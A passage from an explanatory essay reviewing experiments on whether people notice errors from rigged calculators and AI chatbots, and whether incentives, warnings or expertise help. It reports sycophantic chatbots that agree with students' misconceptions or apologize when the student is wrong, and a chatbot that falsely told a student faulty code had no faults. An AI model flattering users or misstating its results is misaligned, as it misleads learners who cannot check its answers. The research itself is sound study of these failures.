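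That explanation doesn't work for the second study, in which 94 of 110 students let about 1,240 pass as the answer to 6,766 ÷ 12, though it was more than double the right answer. Ganor-Stern's college students were correct in 82 percent of trials when the number was wrong by a factor of two. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but even if there were as many lucky guesses as wrong answers, the students could judge the size properly in about 64 percent of trials. Division by 12 may be harder than the multiplications Ganor-Stern used, but lack of ability probably doesn't explain all of the gap between that 64 percent and the 15 percent of students in the second study who didn't let the wrong answer pass. Ganor-Stern had told students to judge the number, while LaCour and colleagues left them to notice the error on their own.

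Contrary to the researchers' expectations, answers that broke a rule were no easier to catch than answers that were only too big. Nearly three in four students in the second study showed no suspicion of the answer 3.45, even though checking it against rough bounds takes only a moment. Suspicion depended more on how hard the problem was to do mentally.

### Numeracy and familiar situations

In all three studies, students who knew more mathematics were more likely to become suspicious. The researchers measured numeracy with 28 questions on topics such as fractions, probability and estimation. On the two problems used in all three studies, a student who scored one standard deviation higher (about four and a half questions) had between 1.7 and 3 times the odds of showing suspicion. If 15 percent of students with average scores became suspicious, doubling the odds would raise that to about 26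 percent.

Students with strong numeracy used the calculator about as often as weaker students, even for −9 × −7. Numeracy helped only when something about the answer caught a student's attention.

The wording of a problem could make students more likely to suspect the calculator. Half of the students saw the first six problems as bare sums, and the other half saw them as stories. In the story version of 1994 − 1942, the student had to say how old her grandmother, born in 1942, was in 1994. In the second study, the odds of suspicion were about eight times as high when the problem was a story. Earlier work by Reys, Bestgen and colleagues had found that people also estimate better when a problem has a context.

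Putting the sum in a story had no significant effect in the first study, when the grandmother was 60. The larger error would have made her 114, which a student can doubt without doing any arithmetic. When the researchers compared the studies, the larger error did not significantly raise suspicion among students who saw bare sums. The increase came from those who saw stories. Everyday knowledge seems to have given many students a limit on the answer that they did not work out from the numbers.

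This probably works only for situations people know well. The story version of 6,766 ÷ 12 was about how much a student had paid per credit hour, and the false answer of $1,240 may not look absurd to someone who has never thought about the price of a credit hour. LaCour and colleagues don't break down the counts for each problem by wording, and only two of the problems with false answers, one of them about an unusually old grandmother, had both versions. So the finding rests on very few examples.

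### A delay, a prize and a previous error

The first study also tested whether waiting would help. Half of the students saw each answer only after four seconds, which might have given them time to make a rough estimate or tempted them to do the sum themselves. The delay did not significantly affect suspicion or how often students used the calculator. But so few students became suspicious that a useful effect can't be ruled out. The estimate is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of suspicion to a doubling. The researchers point out that earlier experiments in which delays changed behaviour had paid people for speed or limited their time. The students in this study could take as long as they liked and may simply have waited.

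The third study offered $5 gift cards to 12 of the students in the top 15 percent. Scores on the numeracy questions were about half a standard deviation higher than in the earlier studies, which the researchers took as a sign that students were trying harder. Over all four problems, suspicion went from 37 percent of cases in the second study (137 of 368) to 41 percent in the third (146 of 359), which was not a significant increase. It was more frequent than in the second study for 6,766 ÷ 12 and less frequent for −9 × −7. The prize was worth about 50 cents to the average participant, so the result doesn't show what people would do with real money at stake. Experiments with AI have tested larger incentives.

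Students who became suspicious did not use the calculator less on later problems. This is surprising, because people usually trust an automated system less after they notice a fault. The students may have blamed their typing, or doubted the calculator but kept using it because it was convenient. In the second study, students who had doubted one of the first two wrong answers were not significantly more likely to doubt the later ones. In the third study they were, but the statistical model for those later problems gave such extreme estimates that this result deserves little weight.

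At the end of the first study, only 4 of the 120 students with the rigged calculator mentioned that something was wrong with it. The figure rose to 47 of 120 in the second study and 54 of 122 in the third. Some students may have had doubts without reporting them, because the final page asked for general feedback on the experience and did not mention the calculator.

Students also had to simplify −5.25², a problem for which the calculator was not rigged. By convention, the expression means the negative of 5.25 squared, or −27.5625. Only 7 of 120 students got it right in the second study and 9 of 122 in the third. Most typed 5.25 × 5.25, got the correct product and then gave a positive answer because they thought the two minus signs would cancel. Number sense doesn't catch this error, since 27.5625 is the right size. A person who misunderstands the question can therefore be wrong even after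 using a working calculator and checking that the result is plausible.

### Is it unreasonable to trust a calculator?

An article in The Conversation defended the students when the 2019 paper appeared. It argued that people have no reason to suspect a calculator, that deciding whether to trust every tool would take too much time and energy, and that nothing bad happened to participants who missed an error. They might have checked a tax form or a loan application more carefully.

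Trusting a calculator over one's own estimate is often reasonable. Suppose a student's rough estimates are off by 15 percent or more one time in five, and she presses a wrong key once in 50 calculations. When her estimate and the display disagree by that much, a bad estimate is the cause about ten times as often as a wrong key. The good estimators in the 1980 experiment may have trusted the altered calculator because trusting calculators had served them well for years.

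The students who rechecked had an even better excuse. Retyping a problem on an ordinary calculator is an excellent way to catch a typing error, because a person is unlikely to make the same one twice. But the rigged calculator repeated its error every time. A student who saw 60 twice could reasonably conclude that she had pressed the right keys, and she had no reason to suspect that the calculator was rigged.

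Trusting the calculator is harder to defend when its answer cannot be right. An estimate may easily be off by 15 percent, but a person who reasons that half of 0.9 is less than 1 is almost never mistaken. If the display shows 3.45, it is much more likely that she pressed a wrong key, and typing the problem again takes only a few seconds. The calculator's reliability is no reason to overlook such an answer, since a working calculator still gives a wrong answer when its user enters the wrong numbers or chooses the wrong operation. LaCour and colleagues designed their false answers to imitate such mistakes. Their students got the same wrong answer each time they repeated a problem, as would someone who kept choosing the wrong operation.

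The experiments can't show how many students noticed something odd but reasonably accepted the answer, and how many never noticed. The objection is a better defense of the first group than of the second, because a student who weighed her own estimate against the calculator's record and chose the calculator has done some checking. A student who copied 3.45 without thinking would have copied 34.5 or 0.0345 just as readily.

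### Calculators that ask for an estimate first

The inventor Ilan Samson built a calculator, QAMA (for "quick approximate mental arithmetic"), that makes such copying difficult. After typing in a problem and pressing the equals key, the user has to enter an estimate before the answer appears. If the estimate is too far off, the user has to try again.

How close an estimate must be depends on the problem. According to Voice of San Diego's *Behold the power of an educated guess*, QAMA accepts only the exact answer to 5 × 6, but takes 550 as an estimate of 23 to the power 2.1, which is 723.81. Samson said it took him about 15 years to work out what counts as reasonable. Math for Love's *QAMA* (2016), an enthusiastic post by a mathematics educator, reports several trials. For 65.86 × 21, the calculator accepted 1,300 and showed 1,383.06. For another problem, it accepted 1.6 and 1.55 but rejected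 1.5. The post gives this problem as 13/21, but that is less than 1, so the fraction must be reversed.

QAMA requires exact answers for single-digit multiplication, which fits the view that children should know their tables. It also makes users try a problem before they see the answer, which helped people remember arithmetic in experiments. And it could help a user notice her own slips. If she means to enter 65.86 × 21 but leaves out the decimal point, QAMA will reject her estimate of 1,300, because the answer to what she typed is 138,306. An ordinary calculator would show the wrong answer without any warning.

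When QAMA rejects a user's estimate, she still has to work out why. The calculator compares each estimate with its own answer, so a rejection looks the same whether she estimated badly or typed the wrong number. If she reacts as the good estimators did in 1980, she will assume that her estimate was wrong and keep changing it until the calculator accepts one. Years of such practice might improve her estimates but also teach her to defer to the machine whenever its answer differs from hers. A version that sometimes gave a wrong answer on purpose, and rewarded users who objected, would also train them to work out whether the mistake was theirs or the calculator's.

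The evidence that QAMA works is thin. UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering's *Calit2 Inventor Creates Estimating Calculator to Help Hone Students' Math Skills* (2008), a press release from the university where Samson developed the prototype, describes a trial in two ninth-grade classes at a San Diego school. The school's chief academic officer reported in a letter to Samson that students gained 80 percent on an estimation test after one week. An 80 percent gain could mean going from 5 questions right to 9. The release mentions no comparison class, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test a second time or from a week of estimation lessons, which students could have had with pencil and paper. The test also measured how well students estimated when told to, which participants in the 1980 experiment could already do, yet they still believed the rigged calculator.

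## Do learners notice when an AI is wrong?

Researchers have run experiments much like the rigged-calculator ones, but with chatbots. A chatbot explains its answers, so users have more to check than a number on a display. But most people in these experiments were still learning the subject it was explaining.

### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it on a website like those that host online courses. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were studying. The 177 participants, college students and other adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

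This gave people much more reason to look for errors than students had with LaCour and colleagues' rigged calculator, but they still had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Some may have doubted a reply without pressing the button, but their practice scores suggest this was uncommon. According to Stevens, people who met errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent on the same problems for people whose chatbot made no errors. The gap would have been much smaller if most people had spotted the errors and looked up the right answer.

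The study was quasi-experimental, so the researchers did not fully randomize who encountered errors and relied on statistical methods to isolate the effect. Differences between the groups could explain part of the gap of more than 30 points, but probably not most of it.

Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own abilities. This makes sense, because a learner who doesn't know the chatbot misled her will likely blame herself for her wrong answers.

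People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Those with little experience of chatbots and those whose first language was not English reported them less often. The errors reduced accuracy most among women and among people who knew little statistics beforehand. Some participants accepted replies because they were new to the topic and thought the chatbot knew better.

### Checking only what seems wrong

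Other participants checked only the replies that conflicted with what they already believed. This can save an expert time, because her beliefs about the subject are mostly right, but it works badly for a novice.

Suppose a learner checks a chatbot's answer only when it conflicts with her own idea. Out of 100 questions, she has the right idea about 20, a wrong idea about 30 and no idea about 50, and the chatbot gets a fifth of each kind wrong. Ten of its 20 wrong answers are to questions she has no idea about, so she doesn't check them. She checks the four that contradict a right idea. The other six are to questions she has a wrong idea about, and she checks those only if the chatbot's mistake differs from hers. She therefore checks at most ten of the 20 wrong answers. She also checks 24 right answers because they contradict her wrong ideas. These checks may teach her something, but they take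 up most of her effort and don't uncover any of the chatbot's errors.

*When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, by Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, reports much the same pattern among primary school pupils. The study took place in an English school in 2023 and used a humanoid robot called Pepper. The 77 pupils, aged about 7 to 11, wrote their own answer to each of 20 maths questions. The robot then read out an answer from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the pupils rated it on a scale of five faces. About half of the robot's answers were wrong or only partly right.

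Pupils recognized 72 percent of the wrong answers as wrong, far more than the adults reported in the statistics experiment. Counts from the study's charts show that this depended on the pupils' own answers.

| Pupil's own answer | Robot was wrong, and pupil said so | Robot was right, but pupil said it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 176 of 217 (81%) | 22 of 533 (4%) |
| Wrong | 156 of 243 (64%) | 108 of 248 (44%) |

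Pupils who had got the question wrong detected 64 percent of the robot's wrong answers, but they also rejected 44 percent of its right ones. Many of them were probably rejecting any answer that differed from their own. Pupils who had got the question right could use the same method and almost never reject a right answer.

The robot also gave some partly right answers, mostly correct results with a faulty explanation. Pupils called these wrong only 35 percent of the time. A child who compares only the results will miss a mistake in the reasoning. A student could have missed one this way in the GPT-4 comment in Munich, which reached the correct result of 945.36 euros through faulty reasoning.

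The pupils had advantages that someone alone with a chatbot lacks. They had to commit to an answer before hearing the robot's, and the researchers asked them to judge every reply. After each wrong answer, the robot apologized and read out the correct one, so they soon learned that it made mistakes. They also sat in groups of up to 20 and may have influenced one another.

### A chatbot that agrees with the learner

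Looking for conflicts is useless if the chatbot repeats the learner's misconception. Chatbots can do this because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of sycophancy on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two programs that used data to make predictions, one of people's incomes and one of wine quality. The researchers had planted four conceptual mistakes in each program.

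Students debugged two programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. For each program, they wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it with the chatbot. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and received a list of the misconceptions that another model had found in the student's question. The researchers instructed one chatbot to agree with the student. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected the misconceptions.

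With the correcting chatbot, students closed an average of 49 percent of the gap between the program's original score and the researchers' best score. With the agreeing chatbot, they closed 5 percent, which was not significantly different from no improvement. Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both about equally often. But the researchers classed 47 percent of interactions with the agreeing chatbot as overreliance, compared with 3 percent for the correcting one.

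These students could check their work without relying on the chatbot by running the program and seeing its score. They sensed that their work had improved less with the agreeing chatbot, yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. In interviews, 17 of the 24 showed no sign of having noticed that one was more agreeable. Several put the difference down to their own questions, much as the good estimators in the 1980 calculator experiment assumed that their estimates were wrong. One student who spent many turns on irrelevant code said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

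Correction did not always work either. One student was sure that a program was not overfitting (learning its examples too closely to do well on new ones). When the correcting chatbot accurately warned that it was, the student noticed the conflict but dismissed the warning and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

The correcting chatbot had more information than an ordinary one, because the model that listed the misconceptions was given the solutions. The 44-point gap therefore exaggerates what students would gain by switching from a flattering public chatbot to a blunt one. The researchers also encouraged students to start from their own hypotheses, so the agreeing chatbot had many misconceptions to agree with.

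### When all the feedback was wrong

An experiment from the same 2025 conference as Li and colleagues' paper seems to show the opposite. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, which worked on 12 maths problems covering three topics. One group received no feedback. The other three received feedback written by a language model, which contained errors on none of the problems for one group, half for another and all for the third.

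Learners who received only faulty feedback improved more between the first test and the last than learners who received none, as did learners whose feedback was always accurate. The group with faulty feedback also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than the group without feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was. Steinbach and her co-authors suggest that learners noticed the mistakes and learned by thinking harder about them. The measurements fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it separately.

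The tool's error rate probably explains part of the difference from the statistics chatbot. If a learner has a 15 percent chance of noticing any one error and the chances are independent, she has an 86 percent chance of noticing at least one of 12 errors. After catching one, she may start to doubt the rest. If all the feedback is wrong, she can be right every time by judging the tool unreliable overall, even if she cannot tell good feedback from bad.

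That skill matters much more when half of the feedback is wrong, because a learner who accepts or rejects all of it will be wrong about half of it. This would explain why, of the three groups given feedback, only the one with errors in half of it did not improve significantly. But with about 63 people in each group, one group's improvement can reach significance and another's miss it even when the true effects are similar.

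Feedback also normally comes after an attempt, so these learners probably had their own answer to compare with it, as the pupils with the robot did. People who asked the statistics chatbot to explain a new idea often had no answer to compare. The two experiments also measured different things. Li and her co-authors looked at performance on the specific problems the errors concerned, while Steinbach and colleagues gave the same test questions before and after the feedback. Seeing a question twice can itself raise scores, but the group without feedback also saw the questions twice, so repetition doesn't explain why the others improved more.

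Familiar material may help too. *From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 165 university students who had spent more than half a semester on introductory physics. After a test, half of them used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to discuss the questions they had got wrong. They had been told that it could be wrong up to 40 percent of the time. The other half talked to it about the history of physics. On a second test, the students who had discussed their mistakes averaged 73.2 percent, and the others averaged 62.7 percent.

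Physics graduate students then read all 822 of the first group's conversations about physics and judged that the chatbot had explained the key concept inaccurately in about 11 percent of them. Students in that group did about equally well on the matching question in the second test whether the chatbot's explanation had been clear or inaccurate. Weijers and colleagues take this as early evidence that discussing the problem helped more than the explanation did.

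The study is weaker evidence that wrong answers are harmless. The researchers had given the chatbot the correct option for every question it discussed, so even a muddled explanation usually supported the right answer. The students did not gain by catching its errors either, because they appeared to accept what it said in 92 percent of conversations. Their earlier lessons may have protected them by giving them background knowledge to connect the right answer to. Someone new to the concept would have had only the chatbot's explanation.

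### Engineering students and GPT-5.1

The highest detection rate comes from students judging answers in a subject they had studied. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, surveyed 38 engineering students who had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Every student saw four multiple-choice questions, each with a solution and a short rationale from GPT-5.1, a late-2025 OpenAI model. Two solutions were right and two were wrong. The researchers selected the two wrong solutions from the model's own mistakes.

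Students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 cases (7.9 percent) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1 percent). Several students who accepted a wrong solution were highly confident, so confidence was not a reliable sign that they had judged correctly.

This may be close to the best learners can do. The survey explicitly asked whether each solution was correct, showed the alternative answers and used basic questions from two standard concept tests. The students had volunteered, perhaps partly because the subject interested them. They also had no problems of their own to solve, whereas the learners in the statistics experiment did and could easily forget to question the chatbot.

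Students who used AI more often tended to judge the four solutions less accurately (a correlation of −0.36). The accuracy score is crude because it is based on only four questions, and it counts correct solutions accepted as well as errors caught. The correlation also doesn't show that using AI weakened anyone's judgment, since students who find engineering hard may use AI more.

### What prior knowledge predicts

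Learners are much better at telling whether an AI is right when they know the answer to the particular question. Pupils who had solved a problem caught more of the robot's errors and rejected far fewer of its right answers. In the maths feedback experiment, learners with higher scores on the first test were better at recognizing faulty feedback, but their scores made no significant difference to how much they learned from it. The statistics chatbot's errors did the most harm to people who had known the least beforehand.

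Broader measures of knowledge are worse at predicting who notices errors. Older pupils were no better than younger ones at spotting the robot's mistakes, though all of them answered questions from the Year 3 curriculum. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict which students noticed that the chatbot was sycophantic. Bo and colleagues studied only 24 students of similar background, so they could easily have missed a real link. But a student can also know a fair amount about machine learning and still have a misconception about the one thing that is wrong with a program.

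A learner can sometimes notice an AI's mistake without knowing the full answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* reprints an exchange in which a student asked how many subsets met certain conditions involving two sets, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {6, 7, 8, 9}. When the chatbot overlooked that 6 belongs to both, the student asked whether this affected the answer, and the chatbot started again. The student apparently couldn't solve the problem but knew enough about sets to see that an overlap might matter. Partial knowledge like this can help a learner spot an error, as a rough bound does when checking a calculator's answer.

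Studies disagree on whether people with more AI experience are better at noticing its errors. In the statistics experiment, participants with more experience reported more errors, but among the engineering students, those with more experience made worse judgments. *The Decision to Verify* found that, among people looking up information, those with higher chatbot literacy were more often right when the chatbot was wrong. The results may differ because people can use chatbots often without understanding how they fail, but the studies measured experience in too many ways to be sure.

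### How planted errors differ from real ones

Experimenters need errors to be common so that they have enough to measure, but real errors can be very rare. In a British classroom trial, human tutors supervised the messages that LearnLM, a Google tutoring model, drafted to pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that the tutors flagged factual errors in 5 of 3,617 drafts, about one in 700.

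One of the five drafts in the 2025 trial misquoted a pupil's answer about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and another contained stray Chinese characters. The count leaves out any errors the tutors missed, but a pupil using such a system would get almost no practice at catching mistakes.

When errors are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber justified objections. Suppose a tool gets 10 answers in 1,000 wrong, and a student judges them as well as the engineering students did. She catches about nine of the ten errors but also rejects about 208 of the 990 right answers. Only about 4 percent of her objections are justified, so she may reasonably stop objecting.

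Other tools make mistakes far more often. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) recorded 23 German children aged 9 to 13 learning Scratch, a programming language made of visual blocks, in December 2025. Their voice tutor, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could see their screens. Of its 1,170 replies about the tasks, 17 percent contained a central factual error, none of them planted.

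The children corrected the tutor 54 times, and some of those corrections concerned its tone or pace. Even if each correction had addressed a different one of the 199 central errors, the children would have challenged only 27 percent of them. Some children may have noticed an error and ignored it. But 9 of the 23 said afterwards that the tutor's answers were always correct, and their most frequent reply to it was "yes".

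The tutor's most common failure was overlooking a mistake in the child's program, a kind of failure that experiments with planted errors rarely include. Of the 603 replies where there was a mistake to discuss, the tutor overlooked it in 371 (61.5 percent). Every statement in such a reply can be true, so to notice the omission, a child has to see that her own program is wrong, which is what she needed the tutor for. Running the program sometimes helps her see this. One child complained to someone else in the room that the tutor said "that is great" when told that the program didn't run properly.

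Some real AI errors change from one attempt to the next, and others don't. The Hechinger Report describes a 2024 study in which researchers had ChatGPT answer each question repeatedly and took the most common answer. This cut its error rate from 27 to 2 percent in college algebra, but only from 29 to 13 percent in statistics. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 mechanics questions a hundred times, and on two of them it chose the same wrong option every time. Asking again doesn't expose an error like that, just as retyping a sum didn't expose the rigged calculator.

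Current models make fewer of the mistakes in these experiments, but that doesn't mean learners catch a larger share of those that remain. GPT-4o answered 59 percent of the physics questions correctly, and OpenAI's later o3 model answered 83 percent. In late 2026, the best chatbots seldom make mistakes in introductory statistics. The remaining errors tend to concern harder material, which learners are least able to check for themselves. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) concludes from students' own accounts that they catch obvious errors, such as references that don't exist, in familiar work but miss subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar subjects.

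A real chatbot also responds when a learner objects. In one conversation in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, a chatbot failed several times to fix faulty code and then told the student that the code had no faults, which made the exercise look impossible. Students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* described chatbots that repeated a mistake after a correction, and others that apologized and agreed. Some apologies are warranted, as with the overlapping sets, but a sycophantic chatbot may also apologize when the student is wrong, so a novice can't tell from its reaction who made the mistake.

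## Do incentives, warnings or expertise make people check?

A person can miss a tool's error because she doesn't examine the answer, or because she examines it and sees nothing wrong. If she examines a share *a* of the answers, picked more or less at random, and recognizes a share *r* of the errors in them, her detection rate is

*d* = *a* × *r*.

Someone who examines only a quarter of the answers could catch four times as many errors by examining all of them, but a novice who already examines every answer can't improve this way. Payment should therefore mostly help people who could recognize an error but aren't looking for one, while novices need more knowledge or a warning that identifies which answers are suspect.

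Small rewards had little effect in two earlier experiments. The prize in LaCour and colleagues' third study did not significantly raise suspicion of the rigged calculator, and learners using the faulty statistics chatbot reported few of its errors despite a bonus. Participants in both experiments did not find out during the task which answers were wrong.

### Payment with feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

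Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71 percent when it had the right answer and 31.5 percent when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80 percent of the time.

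Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands a particular task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. The distinction depends on what the user does, since people can surrender to a calculator too. A student who copied 3.45 from a calculator as the answer to 0.5 × 0.9 had stopped thinking about the problem, as much as someone who copies a chatbot's answer.

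Shaw and Nave measured surrender in the cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Across the three experiments, people followed the wrong answer in 73 percent of these cases, which counted as surrender. In 20 percent, they rejected it and found the right answer, and in 7 percent they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

The 73 percent figure probably overstates how often people surrendered to the chatbot. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to come up with on their own, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. If someone already thought the ball cost 10 cents and the chatbot gave the same answer, it only confirmed her mistake. Accuracy also fell below what people managed alone, which is better evidence that the chatbot misled them.

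The third experiment tested payment and feedback as a remedy on 450 people recruited online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The others received neither payment nor feedback.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20% | 42% |
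| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was right | 12% | 8% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Solved the puzzle with no chatbot available | 42% | 64% |

Payment and feedback together doubled the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected. People also rejected slightly fewer of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still followed the chatbot in 58 percent of the cases where it was wrong.

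Some of the improvement came from working harder on the puzzles, since the paid group also did much better than the unpaid group when no chatbot was available. When the chatbot was wrong, the unpaid group scored about 12 points lower than when working alone, and the paid group about 19 points lower. Each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, so this difference could easily be chance. But these figures are no evidence that payment and feedback reduced the damage.

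Because the same people received both, the experiment can't show which one mattered. Feedback may explain much of the effect. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so someone who followed its first three answers had about a seven in eight chance of learning that at least one was wrong. People who miss errors overestimate the chatbot's reliability, and this feedback corrects that. Outside an experiment or a classroom, people seldom find out so quickly whether an answer was right.

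Payment without feedback had a weaker effect in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). The researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80 percent accuracy. Overall accuracy did not improve. Raters seemed to do better on harder examples, but that result only just reached statistical significance. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the effect of payment on people who have AI advice as largely unexplored. It cites research in which paying workers and prompting them to consider their peers' responses led to more accurate judgments than payment alone.

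More time did not make people reject more wrong answers either. When participants in Shaw and Nave's second experiment consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 75 percent of cases with unlimited time and 72 percent with 30 seconds per puzzle. Time did help people solve the puzzles. When the chatbot was wrong, people who used it at least twice solved 20 percent of the puzzles with unlimited time and 12 percent with the limit.

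### Payment for admitting ignorance

The puzzles suited people who could find the error if they tried. A novice often can't find it, but she can still decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people do this when they have access to AI advice. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of the questions wrong.

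In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recordings of its wrong answers, and the figures were 44 and 3 percent.

The next three experiments, Studies 2 to 4, added payments for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 2 explained the payments once, and Studies 3 and 4 repeated the explanation with every question. In Study 4, the AI's advice appeared automatically.

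| | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 2: answered correctly | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3: declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 3: answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4: declined to answer | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4: answered correctly | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

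In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, even though the AI advice made them much less accurate.

Payment helped a little. People with AI advice gave more correct answers when money was at stake, and in Studies 3 and 4 they declined to answer more questions. They may have done better in Studies 2 and 3 partly because they consulted the AI less often. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid its advice, so the rise in correct answers from 7 to 14 percent suggests they rejected it more often.

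Under these payments, a person should decline to answer whenever she thinks she is more likely to be wrong than right. In Study 3, paid participants without AI answered 27 percent of the questions correctly and 32 percent wrongly, losing an average of half a cent per question. With AI, they answered 16 percent correctly and 76 percent wrongly, losing 6 cents per question. Over the six questions, the average loss was about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it.

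The advice also replaced answers that would have been right. In the groups without payment in Studies 2 to 4, 27.5 percent of answers were correct without AI and 9.2 percent with it, a drop of about two-thirds. Some of the lost answers would have been lucky guesses, but some people probably gave up an answer they knew, as the good estimators did when the rigged calculator disagreed with them.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that, so whether it made sense to follow the advice depends on how reliable they had reason to think a chatbot would be on such questions.

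In July 2026, the researchers put the six questions to three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each gave acceptable answers to five of the six, by the researchers' own answer key. Someone using either model would usually have done better to follow it than to say "I don't know", so the fall from 36 to 6 percent isn't proof of bad judgment. The experiments show how people respond when a chatbot is wrong about something they can't judge, not how often current chatbots mislead people.

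The researchers point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. I would be surprised if the result were very different without feedback, because right and wrong advice look much the same to someone who doesn't know the film.

All three newer models missed one question, about the vehicle the character Monica drives in an Italian comedy. GPT-5.5's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was that she has no car of her own, and Claude's was a Toyota Auris. The right answer is a blue Toyota Aygo. Someone who had never seen the film could have found the problem by asking two of the models and seeing that their answers differed. This check fails when models share a mistake, but it requires no knowledge of the subject.

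### Shorter answers and expressions of doubt

Designers can also change how a chatbot presents its answers. Li and colleagues (2026) tested two such changes with people learning science and mathematics. Learners whose chatbot gave shorter answers were better at detecting faulty logic, perhaps because a bad step is easier to spot in a shorter text. But they did not turn to other resources more often, and a false statement of fact can look as plausible in a short answer as in a long one.

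The other chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that such signals need to be more credible, and that learners who stop using a chatbot need some other way to stay engaged.

A warning on every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. If it puts a warning on all of them, each answer still has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Now suppose it puts warnings on six of the 10 wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. An answer with a warning then has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, and one without a warning has about a 5 percent chance. By checking only the 15 answers with warnings, a learner would examine 60 percent of the errors. But she may trust the other four wrong answers more than she would have without any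 warnings.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, but can judge it better when the wording expresses uncertainty (reported by UC Irvine, 2025). But some ways of showing uncertainty backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares ways of marking uncertainty in individual words or parts of words, in the relations within an answer, and in the answer as a whole. People who saw it marked word by word agreed with the AI more often overall and were no better at detecting its errors.

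When the display marked relations, people clicked on fewer links and searched the web less. They also reported relying more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty. They may have felt that the display had already done the checking. Relying on that information instead of outside sources is risky for novices, because a textbook or website can reveal an error that the AI hasn't marked as uncertain.

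A chatbot's friendliness seems to matter less than people's understanding of chatbots. In *The Decision to Verify*, this understanding affected how often people found the right answer after the chatbot had given them a wrong one, while the chatbot's warmth had no significant effect. This raises the question of whether such understanding can be taught.

### Lessons about where a model fails

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied lessons that describe the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. They use two measures to decide whether a kind of question is worth teaching people about:

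coverage = the model's errors on that kind of question ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers on that kind of question ÷ right answers on it

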